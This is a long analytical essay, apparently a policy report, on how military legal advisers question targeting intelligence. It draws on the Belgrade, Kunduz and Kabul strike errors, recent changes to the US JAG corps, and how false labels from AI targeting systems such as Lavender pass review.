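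Next, the adviser asks for dates. The informant saw the crates three weeks ago, and the latest lorry came last night. The more recent evidence is weaker, because many businesses take deliveries at night.

The adviser then asks what connects the warehouse to the armed group. The analyst says that one of the lorries belongs to a man whose brother is a member. This links the lorry's owner to the group but reveals little about what is in the warehouse. The evidence would be far stronger if a drone had followed a lorry from the warehouse to a launch site, and it would not depend on the informant.

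The fourth question is what the analyst would expect to see if the building belonged to a flour merchant. The analyst replies that bakers' vans would come in the morning, but all the images were taken after dark, when the rocket crews move. The adviser now knows that the absence of vans from the images is not evidence against a flour merchant.

Finally, the adviser asks what the staff could still find out before the strike, and whether it would change the analyst's mind. A drone is free tomorrow morning. Suppose it would see bakers' vans 80 per cent of the time if the building held flour, but only 10 per cent of the time if it held rockets, perhaps because the group had kept a business going as cover. Starting from 70 per cent, the analyst can work out the new likelihood of rockets:

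If no vans come: (0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 91 per cent

If vans come: (0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 23 per cent

One morning's watching could therefore greatly strengthen the case or destroy it. Another night of lorry visits would leave the likelihood at 70 per cent if lorries are equally likely to visit a rocket store and a flour merchant, although it would add to the file and might make everyone more confident.

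The adviser should stop asking when no answer the staff could get in time would change the advice. The adviser should also stop when the next question would require the adviser to interpret the images, and ask for a second analyst if the doubt is serious. If a launcher is about to fire from the yard, the adviser may have time to ask only what somebody saw and when.

### What makes it hard to ask

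These questions are easy to think of, but time pressure discourages advisers from asking them, because few people want a target to drive away while they are still asking about an informant.

Joining late can do similar damage even when there is time. Huntley illustrates this with the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which a commander has tracked a group of suicide bombers for days and calls for her lawyer when the chance to strike is about to disappear. A lawyer who arrives then sees a finished intelligence picture without knowing which parts are assumptions. Huntley thinks that a lawyer who waits in an office for questions has already failed. Maurer (2025) points out in *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?* that Army doctrine gives the legal adviser a dedicated seat in the operations centre.

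Working alongside the staff can also make it harder for an adviser to object. An adviser who has spent months with the same analysts, and has repeatedly seen them be right, may feel foolish questioning them. The adviser also wants to be useful, and the team most welcomes help that lets the strike go ahead.

Rank also complicates asking questions. The officer approving a strike may be a general, several grades above the lawyer. If the lawyer outranks the analyst, an innocent question can sound like a reprimand and get a defensive answer.

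Sometimes an assessment has little evidence behind it for the lawyer to examine. The reviews of civilian casualties that Huntley discusses found that American forces often relied on partner forces' information without vetting it further. In Syria, many strikes defended partner units that had no Americans with them. If the lawyer asks how anyone knows that a building holds rockets, the analyst may only be able to say that the partner force reported it.

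The drawbacks of asking questions are also easier to see than the benefits. A question that delays a strike annoys people immediately, but if it stops the strike, they may never learn whether it saved a family next door. If the lawyer doesn't ask and the strike hits a warehouse that held only flour, the staff may not discover the mistake either.

Huntley experienced the pressures of time and late arrival firsthand. The effects of rank, loyalty and unequal consequences are inferences from how a headquarters works, though at least one of them is probably present in almost any headquarters.

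A lawyer can reduce some of this friction by presenting a doubt as help, which a commander may find easier to accept than an objection. In Defense One's *Legal experts fear Trump admin is ignoring JAGs on cartel strikes*, James McPherson, a retired Navy lawyer and former Army undersecretary, discusses what to do if a commander were receiving unsound legal advice about the strikes. He recommends keeping a personal record and offering to draft guidance to the commander's superiors "that will protect you in the future".

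### The American legal corps since 2025

American advisers have had more reason to worry about their careers since 21 February 2025, when Hegseth announced a search for new Judge Advocates General, the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Most reports say he dismissed all three incumbents, although Maurer counts only those of the Army and Air Force.

Hegseth told reporters that the dismissals would remove "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief", according to Defense One. He also asked for lawyers "who give sound constitutional advice" in a Fox News interview quoted in JURIST's *JAG Firings Spark Concerns About US Military Legal Oversight* (2025). The New York Times, quoted in ABA Journal's *Top military lawyers are fired; will replacements allow more aggressive battlefield approach?*, interpreted the dismissals as an attempt to make the military more aggressive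 and potentially less hindered by the law of armed conflict.

Savage (2026), in *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions*, reports that Christopher Eason, Hegseth's choice to replace the Air Force's top lawyer, came from the Oklahoma National Guard, whereas every previous holder of the post had risen as an active-duty lawyer. The Army's new top lawyer also came from the Guard. Just Security's *Can We Do This?* describes both as less experienced than their predecessors and argues that Hegseth defied the statutes governing their selection.

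In March 2026, Secretary Hegseth ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the department's legal offices. The stated reason was that these offices had become bloated and duplicative, and that civilian work was pulling military lawyers away from advising commanders "where seconds and minutes count". The order, described in Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026), suggested leaving operational law and military justice to uniformed lawyers and giving matters such as property and patents to civilians. The services had 45 days to report overlaps and about six months to make changes.

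In theory, this could help with the problem of lawyers joining too late. Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate who teaches law at the University of Mississippi, agreed that some work belongs with civilians and hoped the review would place military lawyers closer to commanders. Frank Rosenblatt, a retired Army lawyer who heads the National Institute of Military Justice, also told Stars and Stripes (2026) that there was room to evaluate bloated functions, but he wanted public hearings and records. An unnamed insider was more suspicious, telling Defense One that the aim was probably to move legal decisions to the services' general counsels, who are political appointees.

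Critics also pointed out that the administration had itself sent military lawyers to do civilian work. It had approved more than 600 of them to serve temporarily as immigration judges, and dozens more went to work as federal prosecutors. The Air Force told Defense One that it had 1,236 uniformed lawyers, and the Navy about 1,030. Both numbers had risen slightly in a year, but the Navy's civilian legal staff had fallen from about 700 to about 550, and the uniformed lawyers in both services had more to do.

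In June 2026, a House panel voted down a proposal to limit these assignments (Novelly, 2026, *House panel rejects bid to keep military lawyers focused on military work*). Supporters of the assignments said they served homeland security, while opponents said they drew lawyers away from their main job. The same month, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) described a Senate measure that would require an investigation.

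In May 2026, Hegseth created a standing panel under the Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews, to review the whole military legal system. According to Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026), Hegseth wrote that the aim was to support legal advice that "upholds the rule of law" while allowing "decisive action", not to diminish the lawyers' role. The new panel reports to Hegseth. According to Military Times (2026), he had disbanded an earlier panel of 13 independent experts that reported to Congress. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, accused the Pentagon of taking oversight of military lawyers away from Congress.

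Most of the results are not public. Just Security noted that the deadline for the March review had passed with no findings published. On 4 November, the department issued a news story about a review of the military legal system, with "forthcoming" still in its title, according to Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026).

From 1 September 2026, Eason also rescinded all earlier policy memoranda and opinions of the Air Force's top lawyer, which went back 55 years. This change probably matters less for targeting, since the subjects Savage lists are mainly administrative, such as promotions, discharges and religious accommodation. The Air Force told Savage that many of the documents relied on outdated rules and that it had published no such opinion since 2021. Its spokesman said lawyers could still use the old opinions as "persuasive analytical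 authority", but under the internal announcement they may not cite or rely on them as precedent.

### Has the advice changed?

The dismissals, reviews and reassignments are documented, but their effect on what lawyers tell commanders is much harder to establish. Maurer regards the first boat strike as clearly illegal and considers several explanations for why military lawyers did not prevent it. Maurer suspects that commanders left them out or ignored them, but infers this from Hegseth's conduct and the strike itself. The other explanations are that the lawyers gave in to groupthink or that superiors told them to accept a legal conclusion reached higher up.

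Defense One reports that serving lawyers have told Lepper that nobody asks for their views on legal opinions about the boat strikes and the war with Iran, and that they receive finished opinions to implement. This account is second-hand and comes from a critic of the administration, but it fits what former military lawyers said about the authority of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, had earlier voiced a similar fear in Defense One, that military lawyers might be giving proper advice on how to carry out the strikes while the Justice Department overrode them on the larger legal question.

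All of this mainly concerns questions of law, as does President Trump's executive order of 18 February 2025, which made the President's and the Attorney General's opinions "on questions of law" binding on executive-branch employees. Formally, advisers may have the most freedom left to question the facts. A lawyer under that order may be unable to dispute whether an armed conflict exists, but can still ask when somebody last saw rockets in the warehouse.

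Fear could still discourage those questions, because requesting another drone flight delays a strike, and an ambitious officer may not want a reputation for obstructing. *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) provides some evidence of fear, since a former senior judge advocate would speak only anonymously, citing possible reprisal. But that retired officer was talking to a journalist, which is different from an adviser questioning a commander. The article concerned Eric Widmar, co-author of *On Target* and legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who was leaving nearly a year early. Widmar gave family reasons, including two years of living apart from his wife, and his retirement is poor evidence of pressure on legal advice.

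The effect might also come through recruitment. Keith Scherer, a former Air Force lawyer, told Stars and Stripes that Hegseth wants people who are warriors first and lawyers second, and that a few rounds of recruitment would be enough to change the corps. If Scherer is right, the change would take years to show, and serving lawyers might behave much as before.

A proposed study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would examine whether the Justice Department assignments have harmed readiness and morale, according to *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs* (Novelly, 2026). Low morale might make advisers less willing to challenge an assessment, but the study would need to examine their advice to show this.

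## How did strikes based on wrong facts get past review before AI?

It is hard to measure whether American legal advisers now ask fewer questions. Inquiries into past mistakes give firmer evidence, because officials reconstructed what the staff believed and failed to check. In three American strikes, in 1999, 2015 and 2021, crews hit the building or car they were aiming at, but it was not what they thought it was. Officials attributed these mistakes to people, procedures and equipment, and none to AI.

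### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Just before midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber attacked the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade. Staff had mistaken it for the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that bought equipment for the Yugoslav military. The directorate's headquarters was about 300 metres away. About fifty people were in the embassy, and the attack killed three Chinese citizens and injured about 15 other people, according to the committee that reviewed the campaign for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague, the ICTY.

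George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The agency knew the street address of the directorate it meant to target, but the military needed coordinates. None of the three maps the staff consulted showed the directorate or the embassy's current site. An intelligence officer therefore used intersection and resection, which soldiers learn as ways to work out a position by drawing lines from known points. A congresswoman at the hearing referred to "parallel street numbering", so the officer may have estimated where number 2 would fall from the numbers on nearby streets. These techniques give only an approximate position, which may be enough to find a hill but not to tell one office building from another.

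Many people then reviewed the target. The CIA held three meetings about it, but nobody there explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. The agency had never before put together a complete target package on its own. *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, by the American media watchdog FAIR, relays the newspaper's finding that the proposal came from a small office that dealt with the spread of missiles and other weapons and had no experience of targeting or the Balkans.

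Reviewers at US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed the location was correct because the package contained no warning about it. Staff checked the coordinates, but only against what a mapping analyst had entered in a database, which Tenet called a circular process. They also searched for protected sites nearby, but every database that listed the embassy still placed it at the site it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Satellite images showed no flags or seals on the building.

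Reviewers took more care over the target's surroundings than over its identity. John Hamre, then deputy secretary of defense, told the hearing at which Tenet testified that the staff had noticed an athletic facility near the misidentified building and chosen to strike at midnight partly so that nobody would be in the facility.

A lawyer probably took part in the review, but the hearing did not establish what that lawyer saw or advised. Tenet said reviewers had asked about "the legality of the target", but he did not name a lawyer. Neither official described a lawyer's role in reviewing the package, though Montgomery, the lawyer who reviewed fixed targets at European Command, could have seen it.

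In written testimony, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999) explained that senior officers did not normally question how analysts had located a target. They asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target, what role it played in the war and how to limit the damage. Their answers about the directorate may all have been right, but asking how the building had been found might have exposed the error. Hamre believed that they would have questioned the location if the folder had included the method the officer used to find it.

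One intelligence officer, whose job had nothing to do with this target, did raise a doubt. He came across the nomination by chance and remembered seeing information that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May, he telephoned the officer responsible for the target in Naples. That evening he found information that supported his doubt, but he did not pass it on before leaving for a training course. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the strike was planned for that night. He called Naples again and was told that the bomber was already on its way. The staff there recalled thinking he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target. He had not suspected that the building was an embassy, and nobody took his doubt to a senior manager.

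The CIA later dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers. The United States agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the families of the dead and injured. The tribunal's committee found that the embassy was clearly a civilian object, but recommended against a criminal investigation. It thought the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to try to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when "officials of another agency" had given them wrong information.

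That opinion protects a leader who relies on another agency in good faith, but it does not establish that the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. In its passage on the embassy, the ICTY committee blamed inadequate databases without asking whether these inadequacies breached a commander's duty to set up an effective intelligence system. It also relied mainly on public documents, assumed that NATO governments' press statements were generally reliable, and spoke to no one who had directed or carried out the bombing.

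Hamre said that of the 900 targets struck, the embassy was the only one the staff had misidentified during target development. That would be an error rate of about 0.1 per cent, but the figure was provisional because investigators had not yet determined whether human error or mechanical failure had caused 14 of the 30 incidents of unintended damage that Hamre counted in the campaign.

### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

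In late September 2015, Taliban fighters seized the Afghan city of Kunduz, and Afghan forces with American special forces began trying to retake it. On the night of 2–3 October, the Afghans planned to attack an insurgent-controlled compound and asked for air support. The Americans sent an AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft that circles a target and fires guns from its side. Its crew fired on a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), believing it was the compound, which was about 400 metres away.

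*Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice* (Meier and Hill, 2018) describes how the crew came to choose the hospital. The Afghans supplied coordinates, which the American ground commander passed on through a controller responsible for directing aircraft. The coordinates led the crew to an open field, so they searched for a building that matched the Afghans' verbal description and settled on the hospital. Before they fired, the crew member operating a television camera noticed another building that also matched, which was the correct one. The crew tried several times to clarify which building the ground force meant, but the exchanges directed them back to the hospital.

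The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff reached American personnel at about 2:19, and the firing stopped at about 2:38, after more than 200 rounds. The military investigation counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured, while Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its own staff.

The hospital in Kunduz was on the no-strike list, but the usual check against the list failed. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, told reporters in November 2015 that the crew had taken off without a normal briefing or the list. Some of the aircraft's communications then failed. About a minute before firing, the crew sent its headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building it was about to attack. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched the hospital's.

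It is unclear what part a lawyer played. Neither Meier and Hill nor CENTCOM (2016), the American command responsible for Afghanistan, describes any legal advice on the strike. The only lawyer in Meier and Hill's account of the case reviewed the investigation afterwards. According to Huntley, an operations centre coordinating air support usually has a judge advocate, so one may have been on duty, but these sources do not establish what that lawyer knew.

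At Bagram, the useful check was to compare the coordinates with the no-strike list. The aircraft crew could have asked why coordinates for a compound had led them to a field. They tried to resolve the confusion by relaying descriptions to people who could not see what they saw. They might have done better to give the ground force the coordinates of the building in their sights and ask whether those were right, instead of asking again what the compound looked like.

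The investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses. They blamed human error, fatigue, and failures of procedure and equipment, and concluded that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. Campbell nevertheless found that some personnel had failed to comply with both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct warranted possible administrative or disciplinary action. Sanctions ranged from formal counselling to removal from command.

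CENTCOM did not call the attack a war crime because, it said, the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts". The tribunal's committee had taken a somewhat broader approach in 2000 to NATO's mistaken attack on a convoy near Djakovica, in Kosovo. It also considered whether the aircrew or commanders had been reckless enough in failing to take precautions to face criminal charges, and decided that they had not. Meier and Hill doubt that a prosecution over Kunduz would have succeeded, but they criticise the investigation for citing no authority to distinguish human error from a violation of the law. In May 2017, the Army's top lawyer issued guidance to help judge advocates investigate that difference.

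CENTCOM also reported that aircraft now take off with the no-strike data already on board, so a crew can find out that a building is protected without a working radio link.

### The car in Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, American staff were looking for another attacker. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. They followed one for about eight hours, came to believe it was carrying a bomb, and destroyed it with a missile from a drone. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine relatives, seven of whom were children.

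The military treated this as a self-defence strike, so the staff did not put the target through the slow process used for planned strikes. The officer with authority to approve the strike relied on the strike cell's assurance that it was "beyond reasonably certain" about the car.

The Department of Defense defended the strike for nearly three weeks before admitting the mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed it and presented his findings in November 2021. The full report is classified, and Said's public summary does not mention a legal adviser, though one may well have been in the operations centre.

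The staff could usefully have asked what they would expect to see if the driver were simply at work. Reporters from The New York Times later traced Ahmadi's day and found that he had filled containers with water at the aid organisation's office to take home. Staff expecting a bomb could have taken the sight of a man loading heavy containers into a car as confirmation.

Said found that execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, led to the deaths. Confirmation bias can lead people to read ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believe. Huntley reports that reviews of other American strikes also found this bias. In those cases, staff filled gaps in their knowledge with assumptions and sometimes mistook civilians' unfamiliar behaviour for hostility.

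A simple calculation shows how this can happen without anyone inventing evidence. Suppose that staff initially give a car a 1 per cent chance of being the bomber's, which is odds of 1 to 99. They then watch it make eight stops, each of which an ordinary driver would be just as likely to make as a bomber. The stops should leave the chance at 1 per cent. But suppose the staff, expecting a bomber, treat each stop as twice as likely if the car is the bomber's. They will double the odds eight times:

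(1 ÷ 99) × 2⁸ = 256 ÷ 99, or a chance of about 72 per cent

The staff have then become much more confident from eight hours of watching but have learned nothing about the driver. These numbers are invented, but they show why long surveillance is not necessarily a thorough check.

A child was visible on the drone's video about two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child would have been easy to miss in real time, even though people who knew to look could find the image. His warning about hindsight is fair, but somebody who had spent the day looking for signs of civilians might have been more likely to notice the child than somebody looking for signs of a bomb.

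Said found no violation of the law, including the law of armed conflict. The recommendations included better procedures for detecting civilians and having someone with the strike team challenge its conclusions, a form of red-teaming. In December 2021, the Department of Defense decided not to discipline anyone.

Campbell found a breach in the Kunduz strike but Said found none in the Kabul strike, and these findings are hard to reconcile from the public explanations alone. The crews and staff made honest mistakes in both cases. The attackers in Kunduz had clearer warning signs, including coordinates that led to the wrong place and an entry on the no-strike list. That may explain the different findings, but neither official compared the cases.

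### Could anyone have seen the error in the file?

The table separates information the staff had in front of them or in their own records from information they could have obtained only by asking someone else or collecting more.

| Strike | Available in the file or to the staff | Available only outside it | Time for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | Exact coordinates with no explanation of how anyone had found them | The real sites of the directorate and the embassy | Weeks |
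| Kunduz | Coordinates leading to a field; the hospital's entry on the no-strike list | Which building the Afghans meant | Several radio exchanges for the crew; about a minute for headquarters |
| Kabul | A child on the video | Who the driver was and what the containers held | About eight hours for the driver; about two minutes for the child |

The error was easiest to find in Kunduz. Anyone at Bagram could have found it by comparing the crew's coordinates with the no-strike list, without knowing anything about the Taliban or the law. The difficulty was mostly in getting the right record to the right person within a minute. Lack of time made that difficult, but not impossible, before the first shot. It is a weaker explanation for why the firing continued for 19 minutes after MSF's first call.

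In the Belgrade case, checking more databases would only have made a reader more confident, because they all contained the same mistake. American officials had visited the embassy at its new site, and some CIA employees knew where it was. Tenet also found a 1997 intelligence report that gave the right address, but nobody had copied it into a database. Even a reader who knew nothing about Belgrade could have noticed that the folder stated a location without explaining the basis for it.

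The Kabul case falls between the two. The staff had the image of the child but could not have identified the driver from the video alone. They had most of a day to look into the places Ahmadi visited, although sending someone to ask would have been dangerous in a city the Taliban had just taken. They thought they had to act quickly partly because they mistakenly believed the car carried a bomb. A false belief that an attack is imminent can therefore prevent the checks that would disprove it.

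A better lawyer might well not have prevented these strikes. In Belgrade, a lawyer could have asked how the officer had found the building and been told "by intersection and resection". Many lawyers would not know that those techniques were unsuitable for bombing. The question would have helped if the answer had gone into the folder, where specialists could see it.

A legal review of the intended target in Kunduz, a compound, could have been correct, because the crew mistook the hospital for the compound after they arrived. A lawyer at Bagram could have checked the coordinates against the no-strike list, but so could anyone else there. In Kabul, a lawyer could have asked whether the driver's movements had an innocent explanation, but the analysts had watched the car all day and ruled out such explanations too easily, so they might have confidently said no.

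These cases also show little about how often such errors occur. The victims were diplomats and journalists in an embassy, an international charity's patients and staff, and a man whose employer and family could tell reporters what he had been doing. Investigators may never hear of a mistaken strike on a remote house where nobody survived.

Both the Belgrade and Kunduz strikes went ahead after somebody had questioned the target. The intelligence officer telephoned Naples twice, and the gunship crew asked several times which building to attack. Hamre told the hearing that headquarters staff had the authority to stop a strike if they saw evidence that something was "genuinely amiss", but the people who took the officer's calls did not think they had heard any. The officer had doubts about an address but did not ask them to halt the strike. Representative Julian Dixon, the committee's senior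 Democrat, added that the system would not have worked even if the calls had stopped the bombing, because the officer had learned of the target by chance.

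## How does an error in automated target identification pass legal review?

A software error reaches the legal adviser in much the same way as the human mistakes in Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul did. But the software can repeat the error for thousands of people or buildings, and the staff who pass it on may be unable to tell how it arose.

Software has supported targeting for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and it is often hard to establish how they reached an output. A lawyer could check the range calculation, but would find it much harder to check why a system had labelled somebody a fighter.

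### The phone repairer

In this invented example, an armed group operates in a district of 100,000 adults. A military force uses software to score each adult from 1 to 100 on how closely their phone calls, movements and contacts resemble those of known fighters. One resident repairs phones. He moves SIM cards between handsets all day, and several members of the group are regular customers. The software scores him at 83.

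If an officer sets the threshold at 80, a man who scores 83 is listed under "operatives", the same label given to someone who scores 99. A score of 83 does not necessarily mean that he is 83 per cent likely to be a fighter. According to Air Force Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021, but reported 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

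The threshold can also change while the label stays the same. Suppose a list of 2,000 people is 90 per cent fighters, and the officer lowers the threshold to add 1,000 more, only half of whom are fighters. The whole list is now about 77 per cent fighters. Nobody reading the label can tell which people were added at the lower threshold, where it is wrong half the time.

An analyst then checks the phone repairer's entry. The list is long, so the analyst confirms only that the phone belongs to a man of that name and that he is in touch with members of the group. Both facts are true, but neither shows that the label is correct, because his contacts had already helped produce the high score.

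The target package contains the target's name, photograph, usual route to work and the line "operative, confirmed by analyst". It leaves out the score, the threshold, the records behind the score and the share of people on the list who are civilians. This can happen without anyone hiding the information, because the form may have no box for it.

The staff propose to strike the car of a man wrongly identified as a fighter, on an empty road at dawn, and expect no civilian deaths. The legal adviser reasons that forces may attack a member of an armed group whose function is to fight, that nobody else is likely to be hurt, and that striking at dawn is a sensible precaution. This reasoning would be correct if the man were a fighter. But he is a civilian, and the estimate of civilian deaths leaves him out because the staff counted him as the target. The proportionality assessment relies on that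 estimate, so it cannot reveal the mistake.

After the strike, the phone repairer's phone goes silent, and the staff record the death of an operative. If someone later adds him to the known fighters in the software's training data, the software will probably give the next phone repairer a higher score.

### How many people on the list are fighters?

The answer depends heavily on how rare fighters are among the people the software searches. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of the district's adults are fighters, and that the system flags 90 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of everyone else.

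| Group | Fighters | Others | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the district | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Flagged by the system | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| Also flagged by an independent source of equal quality | 1,620 | 245 | 87% |
| Also flagged by a source that repeats the same data | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |

The calculation for the system alone is:

1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 4,900) ≈ 27 per cent

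Most of the people on the list are civilians because the district has 49 times as many civilians as fighters, so even a small share of the civilians can outnumber a large share of the fighters. An officer who hears that the system "finds 90 per cent of fighters" could easily think that 90 per cent of the people it finds are fighters. That would be true here only if the system flagged no more than 200 of the 98,000 civilians, or about 0.2 per cent.

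The same software would do far better if the force ran it only on people seen at a training camp. If 60 per cent of those people were fighters, about 96 per cent of those flagged would be fighters. An error rate therefore depends on the population the system is used on, so a lawyer who asks for one needs to know what that population was.

A second source can help a great deal. Suppose an informant who knows nothing about the phone data is also right about 90 per cent of fighters and wrong about 5 per cent of others. If the force keeps only the people whom both sources identify, the calculation becomes:

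1,620 ÷ (1,620 + 245) ≈ 87 per cent

The force removes 4,655 civilians from its list, along with 180 real fighters. The list would still include 245 civilians, and whether 87 per cent amounts to reasonable certainty is a legal question.

The improvement depends on the two sources making mistakes about different people. If the second source is a chart of the phone repairer's calls, drawn from the same records the software used, it will always confirm the score. The list will still be 27 per cent fighters, although each package now cites two sources. Many real sources are partly independent. An informant may suspect the repairer because members of the group keep visiting the shop, which is partly why the software flagged him. If such an informant confirmed 95 per cent of the fighters on the list and half of the civilians, the share of fighters would rise only to 41 per cent.

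### Why nobody notices

Part of the difficulty is that nobody can examine how some models produce their results. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) consider such models ill-suited to military decisions. Staff may also not know where the data came from. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, point out that a single screen can combine the output of several models and make it difficult for operators to examine the source or quality of the data. This second problem is easier to fix, because a system can display the date and origin of each record even if nobody can explain how the model weighed the records.

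The training data, the examples from which a system learns, may also be out of date because people's behaviour has since changed. Human Rights Watch cites a book by an Israeli intelligence commander that treats repeated changes of phone or address as possible signs of militancy. Bombing drives people from their homes and breaks their phones, so changes that were fairly rare among civilians before a war may become common during it. In the district above, if the share of civilians whom the system wrongly flags rose from 5 to 10 per cent, fighters would fall from 27 to about 16 per cent of its list, even with no change to the software.

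Input data, the records that staff run through a trained system, can also be out of date. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of an Israeli military website. The data included population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census. Such figures would mainly affect estimates of how many civilians were nearby, so an adviser could receive an up-to-date identification of a target with an outdated estimate of the harm. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI can make an existing error more dangerous by turning an outdated record into a proposed target faster than staff can check it. They apply this argument to the strike on the school in Minab, in which Maven, an American targeting system, reportedly played a part.

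Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. According to Human Rights Watch, studies have found that people sometimes keep relying on an automated result despite having information that contradicts it. In the repairer's case, the adviser reads "confirmed by analyst" and may assume that a person independently reached the same conclusion as the software. If the analyst accepted the label because the software produced it, the confirmation adds no evidence beyond the chart of his calls.

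The number of targets makes this worse. One analyst could check the 6,700 people on the district's list in about 37 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than three years of 40-hour weeks at an hour each. A commander who wants the list this week has to find more analysts, accept fewer targets or shorten the checks, and shortening the checks is easiest.

### The lawyer's chance of catching the error

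For a legal adviser to catch a false label, three things usually have to happen: the error leaves a trace in the file, the adviser asks about it, and the answer reveals the mistake. The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(caught) = P(trace) × P(adviser asks, if there is a trace) × P(answer reveals it, if asked)

Suppose one false label in five leaves a trace, advisers ask about half of the traces, and 40 per cent of the answers reveal the mistake:

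0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4 per cent

An adviser who asked about every trace would raise the chance of catching the error to 8 per cent. Including the score, the records behind it and their dates in every package might leave a trace in 80 per cent of cases instead of 20. That would raise the chance to 16 per cent, even if advisers asked no more often. On these invented figures, improving the file helps more than having a more diligent lawyer. If any of the three chances is zero, the review will not catch the error, however high the other two are.

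An adviser who saw the repairer's occupation in the package could ask whether his work explained the phones, and an analyst could check whether he changed SIM cards mainly during shop hours. If the package omits his occupation, the adviser has no particular reason to ask. The analyst might also give the true but unhelpful answer that the repairer is in regular contact with known fighters.

The formula doesn't account for standard questions, such as what evidence there is apart from the score, which an adviser can ask every analyst without waiting for a trace of error. A missing explanation can also be a trace of error to someone who expects an explanation, as it could have been in Belgrade.

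Even so, legal review seems much less effective than a good second source. With a 4 per cent chance of catching each civilian, advisers would catch 196 of the 4,900 on the district's list, while the independent informant would remove 4,655. The comparison overstates the informant's advantage, since few forces have an independent source on every resident, but it suggests that a lawyer can do more by insisting on a second source than by trying to spot civilians one at a time.

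### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed public evidence about such a process comes from Israel's war in Gaza, where the army reportedly used Lavender, the scoring system in Wolf's illustration. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, says Israeli officers set the score above which a person could become a target.

The system apparently used positive-unlabelled learning. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains that the software starts from a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else resembles them. Everyone else is unlabelled and could be either a militant or a civilian. Testers can therefore count how many known militants the system finds, but to estimate how many civilians it flags, they have to investigate a sample of the people on its list.

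Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation in the magazines +972 and Local Call. According to a passage reposted by the website iSideWith, staff manually checked several hundred people selected by the automated targeting system and found that it was 90 per cent accurate in identifying their affiliation with Hamas. The Israeli army then reportedly approved sweeping use of the system's lists, about two weeks into the war.

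Abraham's sources put the number of people marked at up to 37,000, and a 10 per cent error rate would mean that 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. The sample seems a sensible test because it measured the share of the list that was right, which is the figure a lawyer needs. If staff checked 300 people, sampling error would put the true figure between about 87 and 93 per cent. But affiliation with Hamas is broader than having a fighting role in its military wing, so some people the test counted as correct may still have been civilians. The accuracy figure would also stop applying if somebody later changed the settings. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* relays claims by intelligence sources that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, widened the search criteria during the first weeks of the war.

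The sources also said that officers checked very little afterwards. Officers did not have to find out why the system had chosen somebody or look at the raw intelligence. One source spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. An officer quoted by Common Dreams felt that a human added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. According to the same article, most of Lavender's mistakes happened when people passed their phones to somebody else.

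A second system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets. The Conversation cites a report that it generated targets "almost automatically". Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses the same learning method as the first system, though less information about it is public. According to media reports cited by Human Rights Watch, the Gospel's targets included the family homes of suspected militants. If a man was wrongly identified as a militant, his home could therefore be wrongly targeted, even though the file on the house might give the correct address and owner.

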